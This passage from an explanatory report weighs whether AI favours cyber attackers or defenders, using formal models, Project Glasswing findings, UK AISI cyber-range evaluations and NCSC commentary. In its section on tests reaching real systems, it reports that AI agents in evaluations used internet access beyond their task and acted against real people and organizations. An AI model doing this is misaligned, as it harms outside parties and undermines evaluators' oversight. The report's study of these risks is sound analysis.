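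The second possibility is bad for followers. With the ten flaws in the table, an attacker whose AI is only as strong as the defender's gets no zero-days at any level of effort. But an attacker whose stronger AI finds three times as many flaws as the defender gets 4 zero-days when the defender finds two, 5 when the defender finds five and 1 when the defender finds nine, almost the same as before. Overlap therefore protects defenders from attackers with similar or weaker AI, but gives them little protection from a leader.

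Attackers can also avoid overlap on purpose. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, they already concentrate on the parts of a program that they know defenders have not fuzzed. Fuzzing is an older method that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail.

### When new flaws keep appearing

The formula also assumes a fixed number of flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that the number of defects is limited and that AI is making it possible to find them all.

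*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a version of this claim. It studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a chatbot, but the argument is general. Suppose each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding each remaining flaw, repairs work, and later changes do not undo them. A given flaw then survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*, so the chance that any of *N* flaws survives is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. With 1,000 flaws and a 5 per cent chance of finding each one per round, 225 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure that none is left. Ten times as many flaws would take only 45 more rounds.

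Progress is faster if one repair fixes a whole family of related flaws. In another of their examples, each test picks one of 100 possible attacks at random. Fixing all 100 flaws one by one takes an average of 519 tests. If the flaws belong to ten equal families and each repair fixes a family, the average is 29.

The guarantee weakens if the number of possible attacks keeps growing. If a new kind of attack becomes possible every day and the defender needs a day to block each one, the defender will eventually block any given attack, but at least one will always be unblocked.

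Most software keeps changing, so the realistic measure is the number of flaws open at once. If developers add 10 flaws a month and the defender removes a fifth of those present each month, the number settles at 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. If the defender doubles the share it removes, the number falls to 25. If AI then helps developers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the number returns to 50.

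Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Defenders can do the most about this by checking code before release, because nobody has to install a patch for a flaw removed at that stage.

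### When finding a flaw does not fix it

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, people have to write, test and install a patch, which can take weeks. If both sides have found all ten flaws in the earlier example but the defender has installed patches for only six, the attacker can still use the other four. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

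Finding flaws faster can overwhelm a defender. A company that can fix 50 flaws a week keeps up if its tools find 40. If AI triples that number to 120, the backlog grows by 70 a week. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing which flaws to fix first, and that AI helps attackers turn known flaws into exploits sooner.

Faghani simulated a company with 260 connected systems, in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. Doubling the company's capacity to fix flaws brought its risk score to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems, so that break-ins spread less easily, brought it only to 0.83, and doing both brought it to 0.62. Faghani says in the paper's summary that weakening connections can work better than faster repairs, but in this simulation faster repairs lowered the score more. Because the companies are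 invented, the results are more useful for showing how backlogs cause harm than for choosing between remedies.

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if AI doubles the speed of both attackers and defenders. In their main model, attackers who are using a flaw attract more attackers until someone patches it. The average number of exploits per flaw has a limit only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they clear their backlog.

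The number of attackers initially grows at a rate of 0.15, because each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.4 and attackers finish with a flaw and leave at a rate of 0.25. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25. They can patch at a rate of 1, but new flaws arrive at 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for reducing the backlog. The discovery rate and the spare patching rate are both above 0.15, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times.

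Cosandal and colleagues then double the rate at which attackers attract others and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. The number of attackers now grows at a rate of 0.55 (0.8 − 0.25), while the discovery rate rises only to 0.5. The average number of exploits becomes infinite because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers. In reality, the supply of attackers would run out. The average also remains finite in a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades.

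This result depends on which rates stay the same. Cosandal and colleagues did not change how quickly attackers finish with a flaw. If that rate doubled too, their formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. If new flaws also appeared twice as fast, it would give 34 again, because doubling every rate changes only how fast events happen. Equal improvement on both sides therefore hurts whichever side depends more on a step that AI does not speed up. For defenders, that step may be getting a person to approve a patch.

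*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) also finds that equal automation can increase successful exploits. In the model, attackers benefit from every exposed flaw, while defenders must divide limited capacity among the flaws. But when Yun and colleagues replayed records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, a program that adjusted defensive effort over time reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90 per cent on the same total budget. Capable AI could help followers in this way even if it never found a flaw that people could not find.

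### When one side can see more flaws

A lead matters most if better AI finds flaws that weaker AI cannot find at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not cover this, but a small extension does. Suppose there are 12 flaws, and the attacker can see all of them while the defender can see only 10. The expected number of zero-days is then

min(12, *A*) × (12 − min(10, *D*)) / 12.

An attacker who finds all 12 flaws has two zero-days left however hard the defender works, because the defender can find only ten. The defender needs better AI, help from someone who has it, or software without such flaws.

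Mozilla doubts that flaws of this kind are common. Its engineers found no type of flaw that people could find but Claude Mythos Preview could not, and the model found nothing that an elite researcher could not have found. They do not expect future models to discover flaws beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. But their evidence comes from one model and one unusually well-maintained program. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also expects most severe flaws to be simple, except for errors that depend on exact timing, some memory-handling errors, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Its greatest uncertainty is how many of these cryptographic weaknesses remain for better AI to find.

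If such flaws exist, the leader's advantage in finding them lasts until its rivals' AI catches up and those rivals install the patches. Against a defender that relies on open-weight models, which are six or seven months behind in security, the advantage would last more than half a year.

The defender can also benefit from seeing more of its own system than the attacker does. An attacker often has no access to a company's private code or network layout. If the attacker can see only eight of the ten flaws, the defender is safe from that attacker once it has patched those eight, though it may not know which eight they are.

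Defenders can also try to rule out flaws altogether. Lohn points out that engineers can mathematically prove some software secure, and that even a superintelligent AI could not break such software directly. It would have to attack the proof's assumptions, for example that the hardware works as designed, which leaves the defender much less to guard.

### Many layers against many attackers

One zero-day is rarely enough to control an organization. An intruder may also have to steal a password, get past a monitoring system and gain permission to open important files. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well such layers would hold against huge numbers of AI attackers that each try something different. The simplest version of the model gives the chance of at least one successful attack as

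*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

Here *p* is the chance that a layer fails to stop an attempt, *n* is the number of layers, and *N* is now the number of attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability *p*^*n*.

Suppose ten weak layers each fail 43 per cent of the time. An attempt gets through all ten about once in 4,600 tries, so five attempts have about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. With each extra layer, the attacker needs 2.3 times as many attempts for the same chance, so 17 extra layers would offset a millionfold increase in attempts. But 27 layers would be a burden, since each can slow down the system's users.

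Layers are much less effective against more skilled attackers than against more attempts. If better attackers raised each layer's failure rate from 43 to 80 per cent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded would rise from 0.1 to 43 per cent. Attackers with the original skill would have to make about 500 times as many attempts to do as well. Because an attempt succeeds only if all *n* layers fail, extra layers sharply reduce its chance of success, but any improvement in beating each layer also compounds across all *n*.

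Speed works similarly in another version of Lohn's model, where each layer only delays the intruder while the defender looks for it. The chance of getting through all *n* layers unnoticed is e^(−λτ*n*), where λ is the rate at which the defender detects intruders and τ is the time it takes to break a layer. If both sides become twice as fast, λτ stays the same. Attackers can then make more attacks in the same time, but a few extra layers offset that. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, λτ halves. With 20 layers and λτ initially equal to 1, this raises the chance that an intruder gets through from 1 in 485 million to 1 in 22,000. A defender can therefore cope much more easily when both sides speed up than when only the attacker does.

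These calculations hold only if the layers fail independently. If one stolen administrator password opens five of them, those five count as one. The attacker may also have several routes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) emphasizes that an attacker needs only one successful path, while defenders have to account for every path. If a forgotten server has only three of the weak layers, five attempts through it would have a 34 per cent chance of success, and the ten layers elsewhere would not reduce that chance.

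### Attackers that learn

Lohn also considers attackers who learn how to beat a layer and can then get past it every time. Each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch them, and a defender who catches an attacker repairs whatever that attacker has broken. If *u* is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed and *M* is the number of attackers, the chance of at least one breach is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*))^*M*.

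In Lohn's example, an attacker must break through 15 layers, each of which takes 20 attempts on average, and the defender detects 5 per cent of attempts. The attacker therefore fails an average of 19 times per layer, or 285 times in all. The chance that the defender detects none of those failures is 0.95^285, about 1 in 2.2 million. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is only 4.4 per cent.

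If better AI halves the number of attempts needed at each layer, from 20 to 10, an attacker fails only 135 times, and the chance of going unnoticed rises to about 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 attackers, the defender should expect about 98 breaches. If the attackers' skill had stayed the same, it would take about 2,200 times as many of them to produce that many breaches.

Lohn's figure of 4.4 per cent is too low, however, because the formula assumes that every layer takes exactly the average number of attempts, when some attackers will be lucky. An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of breaking a layer at each attempt, and a 5 per cent chance of detection at each failure, has about a 51 per cent chance of breaking the layer before the defender notices. The chance of breaking 15 layers in a row this way is about 1 in 22,000. Of 100,000 attackers, four or five would therefore succeed on average,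 and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent.

The number of layers that would keep the risk below 5 per cent shows which of Lohn's conclusions survive this correction:

| Attackers | Average attempts to break a layer | Layers needed if every layer takes the average | Layers needed if luck varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 16 | 23 |
| 1 million | 20 | 18 | 26 |
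| 100,000 | 10 | 32 | 39 |

With either method, three or four more layers offset a tenfold increase in attackers, but offsetting a doubling of the attackers' skill takes 17 more. By Lohn's formula, a defender gains about as much from making each layer twice as hard to break, or from doubling its rate of detection, as from doubling its number of layers. A follower with good AI of its own might do all three.

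Attackers with a very large lead would not need to be numerous. Lohn mentions the extreme case of an attacker that fails once at each layer of defence and then always knows how to beat it. A single attacker of this kind would get through 15 layers in 30 attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of being detected, it would go unnoticed about 21 per cent of the time.

The model makes two simplifications that matter for AI. It assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because human hackers fear that defenders are listening, but copies of one AI could share everything. It also leaves out how a defender who catches one attacker and repairs a flaw stops every other attacker who relied on that flaw. If many copies used the same methods, catching one could expose them all.

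### Each kind of operation has its own balance

Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, argued in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that it makes no sense to ask whether attack or defence has the advantage in computer security as a whole. The balance depends on the operation, its goal and the adversaries. It also depends on how much each side values the result, so comparing costs alone can mislead.

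Slayton thinks attackers have done well largely because their goals have been simple and defenders have managed their systems badly. When attackers want something more complicated, their advantage shrinks. Sabotaging a factory, for example, requires knowledge of its machinery that engineers may pass on by word of mouth and never put on a computer. This is one reason the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme was expensive. Greater skill at finding software flaws would not give attackers that knowledge.

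Which side benefits varies even among attacks on ordinary computers. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that the search for zero-days will favour defenders in the long run, as fewer flaws remain, but that breaking into live networks will favour attackers for much longer. Many small organizations have weak defences and have been safe mainly because skilled hackers had more profitable things to do, but cheap AI hackers would make these organizations worth attacking.

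Lohn's 2025 review collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and asked how AI might affect each. Some of them show how the same progress can work in both directions:

| Who it favours | Argument | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Defenders design their own networks | Small organizations could get expert help with this |
| Defender | Attackers must get past every defence | Defenders could run more layers, but attackers could try more approaches |
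| Defender | Attacks take time to prepare | Faster preparation would give less warning |
| Attacker | One success can be enough | More attempts would require stronger defences to keep break-ins at the same level |
| Attacker | Attackers choose their targets | More software would offer more targets, but better defences would leave fewer easy ones |
| Attacker | Defenders must keep systems running | AI could check whether a patch is safe, though frequent restarts would still be a problem |
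| Attacker | Defenders have more bureaucracy | Faster progress would help attackers unless approvals also became faster |

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer for the whole field and does not try to weigh the arguments against each other. Several of the attackers' advantages come from how organizations work, so a follower could have AI as good as the leader's and still respond too slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a related example. Attackers can use whatever works, but organizations that run critical services need reliable tools, and AI tools are hard for them to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality.

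Defenders can also try to make attacks not worth the effort. In Majumdar and Chavan's model of this, an attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*.

The left side contains the defender's speeds, with *m* for finding flaws before an attack and *μ* for repairing the damage after one. On the right side, *v* is the daily value of access to the attacker, *r* is the productivity of its search, and *c* is the cost of a unit of searching. If AI makes the attacker's search ten times as productive, the defender can restore the balance by multiplying both of its speeds by about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. But *v* varies enormously between attackers. A day inside a company's network may be worth a few thousand dollars to a thief and far more to an actor that wants to disable a rival's AI, so a defence that deters criminals might not deter a leader seeking control.

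## What AI has done for attackers and defenders so far

During 2026, AI found software flaws faster than people could fix them and became able to break into well-secured test networks without human help. Real attackers also used AI, mostly to exploit old weaknesses. These events are a first test of the theory that defenders eventually gain the advantage as both sides put in more effort. They also show how much a defender's success depends on things other than its AI.

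### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders fix important software before attackers had equally capable AI. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, whose software much of the internet relies on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

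Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. Mozilla could act quickly because it controls the code and issues the updates itself. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool, who were also fixing their own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already on general sale.

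Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be real and as serious as the model had rated them. If the 62.4 per cent rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

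One of these flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Other open-source projects fixed their flaws much more slowly than Mozilla did. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: most of the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public still remained, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

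### What the critics say

Anthropic sells Mythos, so it gains when people believe the model is uniquely good at protecting software. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

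The last complaint has some merit, although publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Schneier's post gives no evidence for the claim about other models. One reader replied that nobody could be sure of the claim without the data that Schneier said was missing.

The most detailed outside count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest of its own. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity tracked the public ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings:

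| Open-source findings | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | About 1,650 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. Garrity considers these numbers damning.

The 217 fixes are about 0.6 per cent of all findings, but this makes maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody had told them about most of the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 flaws that had been reported to maintainers and were still open. Adding the 217 fixed flaws gives 5,083 reported flaws, of which maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

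The ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally, probably undercounts fixes. Garrity found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. He also suspects that an error in the ledger inflates the number of flaws reported to maintainers. But even 442 fixes would be less than a tenth of 5,083, so the delay is real.

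The ledger also leaves out much of the partners' work on their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single release outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. Glasswing has therefore worked best where one organization could find a flaw, write the patch and send it to users.

People are the bottleneck elsewhere. In October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and launched a scanner whose findings maintainers check themselves.

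This moves the work to maintainers without reducing it. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low-severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. So about three-quarters of the 25 assessed reports were false alarms, compared with less than a tenth in Anthropic's May figures, which covered only findings the model had rated high or critical. These results come from one project, and the model's error rate may differ elsewhere, but they show why a maintainer might dread another batch of reports.

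Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and doubts that the rest are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. That may be right, but attackers would also rarely exploit these flaws if defenders had patched them in time. A fairer test would compare how often attackers exploit these flaws with how often they exploit equally severe flaws that other people found.

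Garrity attributes the duplicates to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. This wastes Anthropic's effort, but another person's patch protects users just as well. More than a fifth of the published findings are duplicates, which fits the idea that searchers with similar AI increasingly find the same flaws.

### Simulated attacks on networks

Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on the whole sequence using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's first two ranges, which involve a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance improved by about the same amount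 with each doubling of the computing power used for a run, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget could therefore get further with the same model.

By May 2026, AISI had seen a version of Mythos Preview complete the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These were easy targets, however, because the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

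AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with a security firm and followed many of the practices that experts recommend to defenders (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for models to find.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested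 them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model can do this reliably under the same conditions. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. But the conditions favoured the model, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what public users can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

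The missing security team may matter most. If a team had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the intruder each hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would escape notice about 1 per cent of the time (0.9^42.6), and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20 per cent of the time. Such a team could stop most attacks at either speed, but a faster attacker would get past it much more often. The real difference could be smaller, since a faster attacker may also leave more traces per hour.

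Other actors can get similar tools within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the best open-weight model roughly matched June's best closed model on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither solved AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI had put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it says the gap has broadly held since. If that continues, an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, could solve Zero Energy between about March and June 2027, four to seven months after the test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

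### When tests reached real systems

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the simulations used for security evaluations. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details.

AISI also had an incident, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organizations during its tests, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it to go beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring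 runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

The July attack on Hugging Face was more sophisticated. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) emphasizes that AI found previously unknown vulnerabilities without human help. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this subject, and its report urges the United States to invest more in AI for both attack and defence.

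These incidents show that a model can cause a real break-in even when its operators do not intend one. They are weaker evidence of what a large lead in capability would bring, because using an exposed password takes no special skill. Reports of successful break-ins also do not show how many other systems the models tried and failed to enter.

### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

AISI's ranges test only attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

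With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at each job. The results depended heavily on what counted as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Successes out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

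Defenders seemed ahead of attackers when they only had to patch one flaw, and the difference in success rates was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The difference disappeared once defenders also had to keep services running, because they often broke something while making repairs. Some changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

There were too few matches to show that the two sides were equal. When defenders had to keep services running, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The two jobs are also hard to compare, because each defending agent had full administrator access to its computer, while the attacker received only an address.

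The strictest measure also makes the defenders look worse than they were, because a low rate of perfect defence does not mean a high rate of break-ins. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers, but only 7 of those 33 had both a patch and uninterrupted service. Many of the others had not been patched.

Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best models, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026. The difficulty of keeping services running during repairs is likely to last longer, because it comes from the defender's job and not only from the model's mistakes.

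### Why defenders cannot use AI as freely

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this cost matters outside a contest. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

Attackers get clear signals of success. An exploit either works or fails, and malware can report back once it reaches its target. AI agents are good at tasks with such signals because they can keep trying until they succeed. Defenders often have no such signal, according to Martin's summary of Chismon's argument. If a company changes its firewall and no break-in follows, the change may have prevented one, or nobody may have tried.

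Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off everyone who works remotely, while an attacker may lose little from a failed attack. Someone has to weigh the risk of a patch and take responsibility for the result. Chismon notes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a defensive mistake that does the same.

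Suppose a new firewall rule has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a break-in that would cost £1 million, so it saves £10,000 on average. If it also has a 15 per cent chance of stopping a service for a day, at a cost of £100,000, the expected cost is £15,000 and the rule is not worth adding. It would be worth adding only if the chance of stopping the service were below 10 per cent. An attacker whose tool fails 99 times out of 100 still profits on average if each attempt costs £1 and a success is worth more than £100.

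Many of the obstacles defenders face don't depend on how good their AI is. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, mentions getting money to replace an old server, scheduling downtime for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change that might break something. An AI product can write these requests but can't approve them.

Chismon's argument applies best to people who run networks. People who write software often get a clear signal, because they can check that an exploit no longer works and that the program still passes its tests. This helps explain why Mozilla could fix so much so fast. Attackers do not always get a clear signal. An intruder inside a network may not know whether the security team has noticed and is watching.

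Chismon suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. For riskier uses, he proposes judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those standards, disconnecting one employee's laptop for an hour would be much easier to justify automating than changing how the whole company logs in.

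The NCSC is also planning a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly describes pairs of agents that may work without human intervention, one looking for weaknesses and the other defending against them. Chismon accepts that making such actions safe enough is an unsolved problem, but says organizations cannot wait until it is solved.

### Organizations that patch slowly

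Organizations that are slow to install patches are in the most danger, because a published patch also helps attackers. The NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

AI affects these organizations by helping attackers turn patches into exploits faster and by leading software makers to issue more patches. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

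Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to produce an exploit after a patch came out, and an organization received 10 patches a month. Now suppose they need one day, and the organization receives 50 patches a month. If attackers write an exploit for every flaw, the average number of exploitable flaws on its systems changes as follows:

| Time to install a patch | Exploitable flaws before | Exploitable flaws after |
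|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 20 | 148 |
| 14 days | 0 | 22 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |

The organization that takes 90 days to patch used to be exposed to each flaw for 60 days. It is now exposed for 89, and there are five times as many flaws. The organization that takes two weeks used to be safe but is now exposed too. Real attackers would not write an exploit for every flaw, so the numbers would be lower in practice, but the same progress in finding flaws can still protect organizations that patch quickly and expose those that patch slowly.

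Ninety days is a realistic delay, since Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, as Poireault's magazine reported in October. Some systems take far longer. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026), by the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated a program on it that depends on even older software. Meanwhile, an attacker with AI can prepare exploits for tens of thousands of targets without needing a committee's approval.

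According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, urged organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributed British organizations' exposure to years of "tech on the cheap".

Defenses that do not depend on any single patch matter most to organizations that will never install every update in time. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs so that staff can spot an intruder.

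### More patches, then more attacks

In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Patching then sped up further. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne says that major companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, although Horne expected one.

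Three weeks later, however, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described a rise in attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these attacks were assisted by AI and affected organizations in several sectors. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software originally meant for authorized security testing. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

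Both statements can be true, because attacks that use AI can increase without the total increasing if some attackers have switched tools. The NCSC gave no figures to show whether this happened. It also said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. So the attacks do not show that criminals are finding flaws of the kind Glasswing looks for.

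Attacks did not rise as fast as patches, partly because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. In *Dichotomies* (2026), Ellis points out that flaws in PHP, which runs on a huge number of websites, are hard to turn into an exploit that works widely. He says that industrial-scale exploitation has not happened yet, but considers it almost inevitable. Another possible reason is that criminals whose methods already worked did not need new ones. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

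MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) questions whether the speed of AI attacks is new, citing WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom and spread on its own to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers without AI. But WannaCry relied on one exploit, while the NCSC says the new tools search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. The new tools are noisy and easy to detect for now, which gives watchful defenders an advantage, but the NCSC warns that it may not last.

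A few attackers have relied on AI more than the typical criminal does. Booz Allen cites a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. These cases show that well-resourced attackers can already hand much of an operation to AI, but they don't show how often this happens.

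### The case that defenders will gain in the long run

Many officials expect attackers to benefit first and defenders later. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* says AI makes attacks easier in the near term but has strong potential to improve defences in future. Anthropic expects a similar order, with a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

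The main reason for long-run optimism is that developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release their code. One repair in a widely used library can also protect every product that includes it. Anthropic therefore hopes that important code will become much harder to break into and hacking far less common. The company would benefit if developers bought its AI for this work, but the argument does not depend on whose AI they use.

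Defenders can apply AI to more than code. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on how AI could help people strengthen systems and detect threats. Detection could give defenders a large advantage if it continues to take few resources to watch for the many traces an automated attack leaves.

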